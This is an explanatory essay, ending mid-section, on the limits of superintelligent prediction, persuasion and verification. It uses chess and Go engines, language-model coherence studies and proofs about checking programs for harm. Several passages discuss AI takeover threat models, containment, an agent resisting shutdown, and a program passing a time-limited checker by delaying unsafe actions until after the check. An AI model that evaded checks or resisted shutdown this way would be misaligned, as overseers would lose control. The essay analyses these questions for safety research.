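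Wolpert also proves that two predictors cannot both predict each other if people can choose their questions independently. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if his answer matches Alice's, and Alice is right only if her answer differs from Bob's, so they can't both be right. In any group of such predictors, at most one can predict all the others.

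In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) described Laplace as wrong "in a limited sense", which seems fair. The proofs show that no predictor can guarantee a correct answer to every question, but they rely on questions about the predictor itself or a rival predictor. They don't rule out an agent that predicts what every person will do, as long as none of those people can predict the agent. The proofs matter more in a world with several superintelligences, because at most one of them could be certain of predicting all the others.

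### Predicting someone who tries to avoid it

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a more practical case. He imagined a person who cares more about proving a prediction wrong than about which option she chooses, a motive he said was common in "cards, business, love, and war". Suppose she knows everything the predictor knows about her and has time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will choose A, she chooses B. The predictor's information therefore leads either to a false prediction or to none. Keeping the prediction secret or reversing it doesn't help the predictor, because she can work out what he will predict either way.

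Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that this argument depends on a hidden premise that both people can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what she will do, including her attempt to work out his prediction. She in turn has to work through his whole calculation. In a simple version, each needs to do at least one more step than the other. If she can do 1,000 steps, he needs 1,001, but then she needs 1,002, so no pair of numbers allows both to finish. Either the predictor or the person trying to avoid prediction could therefore succeed against any given opponent if they had enough computation.

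The side with more computation therefore has the advantage, whether it is predicting or being predicted. A person would struggle to outthink a superintelligence trying to predict her, or to predict one trying to surprise her.

But a weaker agent can protect itself by choosing at random. Scriven noted that if there are *n* options, this reduces the predictor's chance of success to 1/*n*, and that a device based on quantum randomness seems unpredictable even in principle. If a guard uses such a device to choose between two patrol routes, a superintelligence has only an even chance of guessing the route in advance, though this won't help much if both routes leave the same door unwatched.

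### Facts whose consequences are out of reach

An agent can have all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them. In Wolpert's example, someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the result. Only one pair of primes gives that product, but the agent still has to find them.

Checking that 53 × 61 = 3,233 is easy, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 alone is harder. The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Many encryption systems use 617-digit products of two primes. By the usual estimate, the best published method for ordinary computers would need more than 10^33 steps to find the primes. A machine doing 10^18 steps a second would take over a hundred million years.

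This limit is less secure than the one chaos imposes. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't find the primes quickly, and a large quantum computer could do so with a known method. A superintelligence might discover a better method, or bribe someone who knows the primes. Other questions are undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer them correctly for every input, however long it runs.

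### Whether the ceilings protect people

Chaos would matter greatly to human safety if it made superintelligence less useful. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. A superintelligence could play chess much better than people can, but not tic-tac-toe. In pinball, not even a superintelligence could plan many bounces ahead, so it would have to rely on faster reactions or on shots that avoid the chaotic parts of the board. If a struggle for control of the world resembled pinball, a superintelligence might gain less from its intelligence than people fear.

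Chaos rules out some stories about superintelligence. In one, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI controlling factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because it depends on too many unpredictable events. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people base their worries on a story like this.

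According to AI Impacts' summary of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed predictions are possible, and that even the best planners have to rely on rules of thumb for long-term goals. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that an AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers.

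AI Impacts doubts that people with AI advisers could compete with a superintelligence. Good rules of thumb are hard to find and to apply, so intelligence still helps, although each increase may help less. The Swedish pattern could also arise because chief executives need other qualities, such as charisma. The data cover only people, and the gap between a person and a superintelligence could be far larger than any gap between two people.

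The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to have little room to surpass humans in some important domains. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

One reply is that chaos also limited people in 1800, yet later generations built aeroplanes and eradicated smallpox. Anyone who thinks chaos would stop a superintelligence therefore needs to show that people have already found most of what is predictable in the world, and nobody has shown this.

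Planners can also avoid chaos. Professional pinball players, for example, catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, instead of trying to predict a long series of bounces between the disks.

A planner that can't avoid chaos may be able to control it. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its course after every second bounce. The error would grow to about 2.5 mm before each correction, so she could keep the ball in play for a thousand bounces without predicting more than two bounces ahead. A system that corrects its course like this has to keep observing the world and acting on it, so cutting off that access may limit it more than chaos does.

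In a contest, even a slight advantage in prediction can be decisive. A trader who can reliably foresee share prices one second before everyone else can get rich without knowing tomorrow's prices. The limits on prediction restrict how elaborate a superintelligence's plans can be, but they don't show that people could compete with it.

### Persuasion as a test case

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. To find the most persuasive message for someone, a superintelligence might try to simulate that person's brain and test thousands of messages on the simulation. AI Impacts argues that chaos could make this impossible, because errors in simulating chaotic neurons typically grow large in less than a second. The group thinks the upper limit on persuasion may be fairly low.

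*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses. The table shows how far each group shifted people's ratings, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

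| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, which is more than the debaters' lead over random members of the public. None of the human persuaders in the political debates reliably matched it. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

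The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster, not through any special insight into its listeners. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

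These results suggest that having an unpredictable brain doesn't protect people much against ordinary persuasion. The AI could shift people's opinions on average without predicting any individual's response, just as a casino can make money without predicting any single roulette spin. The results also show that it is possible to be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, at least in text conversations between strangers.

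But among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also far from acting seriously against one's own interests, so the experiments don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They also don't show how persuasive a superintelligence could be, because they tested existing models for only a few minutes at a time.

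### Omniscience as a worst case

Some people who accept all these limits still assume an all-knowing agent on purpose. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test is to consider whether an AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. If it would, people are safe only because of what the AI cannot do, and they may be wrong about what it cannot do. For example, the two-week limit on weather forecasts seemed firm for decades, but meteorologists are now debating it again.

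Cryptographers also plan for very capable opponents. They normally assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works and lacks only the secret key. The one-time pad is a cipher that is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computation. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. A five-letter coded message could stand for HELLO, LATER or any other five letters, depending on the key, so the attacker learns nothing about the original message except its length.

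This security requires the sender and receiver to share a secret key as long as all the messages they send. Most people therefore use ciphers with short keys, which are secure only if certain calculations are too hard for the attacker. Even the one-time pad would fail against an omniscient attacker, who would already know the key.

Assuming that an AI is omniscient can also lead developers to reject useful precautions. Such an AI would know every password, recognise every hidden test and foresee every random patrol, so a developer who planned only for omniscience would have no reason to use any of them. But these precautions can work against an AI limited by physics. The assumption is more useful for checking whether a system's goals would be safe if it became more powerful than for choosing safeguards.

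Even as a check on goals, the omnipotence test rejects systems that are safe because they are weak. A chess engine that would do anything to win might fail the test, though it is harmless when run on a laptop.

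## How far measured systems fall short of the ideals

In most domains nobody knows what perfect performance looks like, so we can't measure how far a superhuman system falls short of it. Chess with only a few pieces left is an exception. A computer can start from every checkmate and work backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The result is a tablebase, which gives the outcome of perfect play from each position. Tablebases now cover chess with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that working backwards has also helped researchers solve some whole games, including checkers and Nine Men's Morris.

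### Superhuman chess against perfect chess

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Leela copies the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who is winning. The engine then searches the promising continuations before it moves.

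Haque and colleagues tried a barely trained network and a strong one on about 20.6 million positions with four pieces. They counted a mistake whenever the engine's move threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. A slower route to the same win did not count. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| | Network alone | Network with a search of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
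| Strong | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions. It made none at all in 54,000 positions with three pieces.

More search usually removed mistakes, but not steadily. In one position, the strong network ranked a winning pawn move first. After a short search, the engine switched to a king move that only draws, and it didn't settle on the winning move until it had searched about 2,700 steps. Another position took about 12,000 steps. These are the simplest positions in chess. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela searched 60 million positions and still missed a forced checkmate.

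If no person would have noticed a mistake that the tablebase reveals, the engine could still be efficient relative to people. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, studied some mistakes that people probably would notice. In these positions the weaker side has a single pawn left, and human players rarely miss a chance to capture it. Using its network alone, Stockfish, another leading engine, made mistakes in 0.26% of won positions where White had a queen and a rook against the pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish got wrong, but in only 57.5% of those it played correctly. A club player who knew nothing about neural networks could therefore have learned where to look for its errors. Engines normally use search, however, and it sharply reduced both engines' mistakes in the four-piece endings where Sadmine and colleagues tested it.

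### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Tablebases show how often an engine errs across all positions, but to win, an opponent needs only one kind of error that she can cause on purpose.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find errors in the play of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go programs usually learn by playing themselves. This adversary instead played a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and could check what KataGo's network would do in any position. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

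Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges how much danger the ring is in and loses all of it. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

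KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversarial program that beats KataGo. The Elo formula cannot represent a cycle like this. A rating predicts results against opponents similar to those it was based on, and those opponents hadn't used thousands of hours of computer time to look for one specific flaw.

This also shows how a judgement of efficiency can go out of date. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. For the next six years, a Go player could reasonably have assumed that the top programs made no mistakes she could foresee. But they did make mistakes that an amateur can understand once someone points them out. Relative efficiency describes what an observer can foresee at a given time, so it is weak evidence about what a determined search would find.

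The flaw proved difficult to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix it. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, and the retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that used a larger, more oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

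Their second approach was to improve the program and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final program usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at the same 65,536 positions. Their third approach was to build a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness. An adversary beat that program in 78% of games.

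People find these rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The programs seem to have learned each version separately, and not what the versions have in common. There was some progress, though. After the arms race, a freshly trained adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation, and in the arms race the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defences. These results are for programs from 2024 or earlier, and later training may have closed the gap.

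The ring trick is weak evidence that a person could stop a dangerous system. Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Someone with only one chance to stop a system that can learn would have neither advantage.

### How much material a skill gap is worth

A weaker player can also make up for a lack of skill with extra resources. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, so the results show roughly how much material offsets a given gap in skill.

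Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the results of games played on 29 November 2025 between strong human players and versions of Leela adapted to odds play. In most games Leela started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed, on a home computer that was playing up to 12 games at once. It won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five.

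Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 155 points. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so it played like someone rated 2321, a strong master, despite the missing rook. With only 31 games, luck could easily have moved that figure by 100 points in either direction.

When the chess engine Leela started without a rook, people beat it only if another engine rated their play at least 97% accurate. Some players lost with 90 to 92% accuracy. According to the tournament report, Leela kept the positions so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. The winners simplified into endings where their extra material decided the game.

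In faster games, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela started without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and still won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine. Its performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in the longer games, which suggests that the extra time helped the humans by about that much.

In a 2026 challenge with an even bigger handicap, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over a series of blitz games. International masters, grandmasters and one other strong player played over 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Only the elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished with a winning score, taking the prize by 20 points to 14.

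The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, wrote up the challenge, so these aren't independent tests. Casual online results probably overstate Leela's strength more than the Jerusalem results do. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or move on to harder odds, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela's quick replies may also lead online players to rush. The prizes in Jerusalem gave players a reason to take their time.

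To win these games, Leela has to pick moves that people find hard to answer. Perfect play in the tablebase's sense doesn't explain how it does this. A player who is a rook down is almost certainly lost against a perfect opponent. Tablebases can rank losing moves by how long a perfect opponent would need to win, but the move that holds out longest may still be easy for a person to answer. Sadler, a grandmaster who has analysed the project's games, observes that in odds chess, finding the best move matters much less than creating and keeping tension. Being far better than people at beating them therefore involves knowledge of the mistakes people make, which isn't part of the ideal of perfect play.

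The games suggest that neither intelligence nor resources always wins, and that the side with more resources does best when it limits its opponent's options. One commenter on the odds data, who had played only about 15 ordinary games in his life, eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. He traded pieces until it had so few moves that he could check each one. Outside chess, a system that gained some resources early might be able to use them to get more, and nobody would be enforcing the rules.

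### Teaching people what AlphaZero knows

A superhuman program's moves become less mysterious if people can learn the ideas behind them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have.

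AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, *v*, in the space of those lists. To find one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line that it had also considered. They then looked for a direction that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ from the worse one. In other words, the preferred line always has at least as much of the concept. Many directions may pass this test, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to involve few of the network's numbers.

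Researchers studying AlphaZero's chess kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI program learn and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, most players would capture with a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin a slow regrouping on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

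Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions like this, studied AlphaZero's moves in further examples, and then tried new positions. Their choices matched AlphaZero's more often after they studied its moves. So people can learn at least some of a superhuman program's knowledge, even when that knowledge didn't come from humans.

The study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is like this, because Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that didn't help another program learn. It also tested only four players, and their agreeing with AlphaZero more often on chosen positions doesn't show that they became stronger players. The players were already among the best in the world. In most domains where people might have to supervise a superintelligence, they may be further behind it than a grandmaster is behind AlphaZero.

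### Does capability bring consistency?

A chess program has one goal, which its designers chose. It is much less clear whether greater capability makes general-purpose AI models pursue any goal consistently, as coherence arguments suggest it should. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines this through how models fail. A model that reliably pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time, while a "hot mess" should fail differently from one run to the next.

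They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose an automatic controller is meant to stop a train at a mark on the platform. An old controller stops the train one metre past the mark half the time and five metres past it the other half. On average it stops three metres past the mark, so its bias² is 9. Each stop is two metres from that average, so its variance is 4. A new controller stops the train exactly at the mark half the time and two metres past it the other half.

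| Controller | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| New | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The new controller is more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias fell faster than its variance. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean a system has become more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of distances. For software, they recorded which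 automated tests each repair passed.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on every task. Differences in question difficulty can't alone explain this pattern. When Hägele and colleagues divided repeated runs of the same question into a longer half and a shorter half, the longer runs were considerably more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

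The effect of scale was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, which also happened with the train controllers. In a survey, some people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. That may reflect how people judge coherence more than it reflects intelligence.

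Averaging several attempts reduces error-incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of *E* answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and the bias stayed the same. Averaging four stops by the old train controller would cut its variance from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence to 10%. But a train makes each stop only once, so its stops can't be averaged this way, and neither can most actions an AI agent might take in the world.

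### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They didn't test why longer runs are more incoherent, but suggest that random variation builds up unless something corrects it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because consistent errors build up too, and faster. Suppose a robot drifts one centimetre to the left at each step on average, with random sideways errors that add 100 square centimetres of variance at each step. After ten steps its bias² is 100 and its variance is 1,000, so its error-incoherence is 91%. After a thousand steps its bias² is 1,000,000 and its variance is 100,000, so its error-incoherence is 9%. If an AI system had even a slight, steady bias that nothing corrected, that bias would account for most of its error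 on a long enough task. The measured models showed the opposite trend, but extending it to much longer tasks means assuming that they have no such bias or that they correct it.

The study also measures errors against a set target. Its main tasks have right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives weren't seriously at odds with what they wanted on those tasks. They say that where developers specify the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. People who worry about misaligned goals mostly worry about that case, and science questions can't be used to detect it, because a model with a dangerous goal might still have good reason to answer them correctly.

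Varied behaviour can also serve a single purpose, as when a driver takes a different route to the airport each day. Hägele and colleagues measured how much the content of a model's replies varied on the open-ended safety questions, which have no right answer. An agent that always resisted being switched off, but gave a new excuse each time, would look incoherent by that measure. Investigations of the 2026 incidents with AI agents, described in a later section, are more relevant to what agents pursue over long tasks.

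All the models in the study date from 2025, and the best systems of late 2026 are much more capable. The results on scale come from comparing models of different sizes within one family, not the strongest models of successive years.

### Preferences that become more orderly with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion in *Utility Engineering* that seems to contradict the hot mess theory. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders.

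To summarise the answers, they gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes are one unit apart in utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models were also more decisive and less likely to have circular preferences. The largest had them in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would have them in 25%, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices among three pairs are circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average that expected-utility theory requires.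 When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

A system can have orderly preferences without having goals. A program that always picks the outcome that comes first in the alphabet has no circular preferences and is never undecided, but it doesn't want anything. The open questions are better evidence because they test whether a ranking carries over to another kind of answer, but in almost 40% of cases it didn't. They also test only what a system says it would do, such as which painting it would save, rather than what it does.

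Forced choices don't show whether a model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes is indifferent or has a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. The wording of the question also matters. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. If its preferences were coherent across both kinds of question, its answers would agree.

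One of Mazeika and colleagues' own results is evidence against coherence. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that the models' choices fit a hyperbolic curve more closely as the models got larger. In a simple version of this curve, a delayed payment's present value is its amount divided by 1 + *t*, where *t* is the delay in months. Suppose an agent that values money this way can have $100 in 12 months or $150 in 13. The first is worth 100/13, or $7.70, today and the second is worth 150/14, or $10.70, so the agent would pay a small fee to switch from the first to the second. A year later, the $100 is available at once and the $150 is worth only $75, so the agent would pay another fee to switch back. Mazeika and colleagues take the hyperbolic pattern as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but it would also make the models easy to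 exploit if they acted on it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Mazeika and colleagues ask the same question repeatedly and study the pattern in the averages, while Hägele and colleagues study how far single runs stray from the average. A model that picks the same outcome 84% of the time can fit a utility function very well and still do something else on about one run in six. Mazeika and colleagues tested even older models, including GPT-4o, so newer models may differ in their averages, their scatter or both.

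## What can be proved about an arbitrary program's safety

Experiments on chess engines and language models cover only the cases people try. A proof could cover every case, so some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone switches it on. But an AI system is a computer program, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer every question about what programs will do. Some authors conclude that nobody could ever guarantee the safety of a superintelligence.

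### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if it finishes, because a program that is still running might finish later.

Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose a program H always answers correctly. A second program, D, takes the text of any program *p* and uses H to find out whether *p* would halt if given its own text. If H answers yes, D enters an endless loop. If H answers no, D halts. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

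The proof shows that every candidate for H makes a mistake on some program, but it doesn't provide one program that defeats every candidate. For any single program and input, either the checker that always answers yes or the checker that always answers no is correct, though people may not know which.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A checker that could recognise such a property could also solve the halting problem. Assume that a program which runs for ever without doing anything lacks the property, and let *q* be a program that has it. To test whether a program M halts on an input *w*, we can write a new program that runs M on *w*, discards the result and then behaves exactly like *q*. The new program has the property exactly when M halts, so the checker could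 tell us whether M halts. If the program that does nothing has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which a checker can easily determine.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans. A controller blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a computation T and an input I and does two things:

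1. It runs T on I.
2. It carries out HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people.

The first step happens in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I. If T doesn't halt, HaltHarm never reaches the second step. A perfect harm-checker could therefore decide, for every T and I, whether T halts on I. This is impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

This proves that no single program can say correctly, for every program and every input, whether running it will do harm. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the checker is, so a superintelligence couldn't check every program perfectly either. Even very simple programs can be hard to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program a few lines long that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't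 the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18. Anyone can understand the program, but nobody can say whether it will ever open the safe until the conjecture is settled.

Alfonseca and colleagues reach their conclusion about superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can run any program on any input. This gives a result about a single machine, because a checker for a system that faithfully runs whatever program it receives has to be right about every program anyone could send it, including HaltHarm. But a laptop with unlimited memory would also be such a system, and Turing observed that a person with enough paper who strictly follows written instructions would be one too.

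### Particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to judge only the program they have written, not arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, have even shown that an operating system meets its specification.

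No single method can determine whether any given computing machine will run for ever, but people have settled the question for machines with only five internal states by finding a method for each kind. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people believed about 40 of these machines would run for ever but hadn't been able to prove it. They took this as a sign of how hard it would be to check a superintelligence. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines in 2024.

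CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is true, but the AI may be less useful, since writing and running code is part of what makes today's AI agents useful. Developers can instead limit what the code can do. In the proof, all the harm comes from HarmHumans(). If no program an agent writes can carry out a harmful operation, "this is harmless" is the correct answer for every one of them, including those that never finish. Developers still have to show that the limit works, but that means checking one particular piece of software rather than arbitrary programs.

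### Checkers that refuse what they cannot verify

Alfonseca and colleagues rule out a controller that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. Blocking everything would meet the first requirement alone. They say that people will have to accept some small rate of error in practice, but a controller can be designed to err only by blocking harmless programs.

Linux already has such a checker, the eBPF verifier, for small programs that extend the core of the operating system. It admits only those it can prove safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with a proof of its safety, which is much easier to check than to find.

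Pérez-Acle shows that any such checker must reject some safe programs, including one about as long as the checker. This program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker never approves an unsafe program, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is therefore safe, but the checker can't approve it.

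It is hard to say how many useful programs a cautious checker would refuse. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Cautious methods settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and made no mistakes. A cruder rule, which approved a system only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it, did worse on another set of toy systems. It approved 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Programs that people want an AI to write are much longer and aren't a random sample, so these results are little evidence of how many of them a checker would refuse.

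A checker that only watches a program run for a while can make the more dangerous mistake of approving an unsafe program. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long, while watching for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. A capable system could still pass the 128-step test by writing a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129, but this delay would not help it pass a checker that requires a proof of safety.

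Some requirements are harder to check than "never open the safe", where a violation is visible when it happens. Suppose a program must eventually answer every customer. If one customer is still waiting, the answer may be about to arrive, and if every customer so far has an answer, the next may wait forever. Watching the program therefore can't confirm that it keeps this rule or that it breaks it. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules about things a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can show that the program published the statement first, but not that the action was good.

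### What finite memory changes

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory, counting everything that determines its next step, can be in only 2^*m* different states. If it receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2^*m* steps, and after that it only repeats what it has already done. A checker can therefore run the program for 2^*m* steps to find out whether it will ever do anything forbidden.

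This is rarely practical. A phone has tens of billions of bits of memory, but even 100 bits have about 10^30 possible states, and a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need 40,000 years to go through them.

A cleverer checker can't avoid this much computation in every case. For any time limit T, Pérez-Acle constructs a short program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before T, the program has time to make the prediction wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly as long as T on that program. It also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. So although safety is decidable for finite machines, deciding it can take too much time and memory to be practical.

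But this worst-case running time applies only to checkers that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A checker can still refuse a program quickly, and an engineer can avoid the worst case by writing a program so that its safety is easy to prove.

### Systems built to stop

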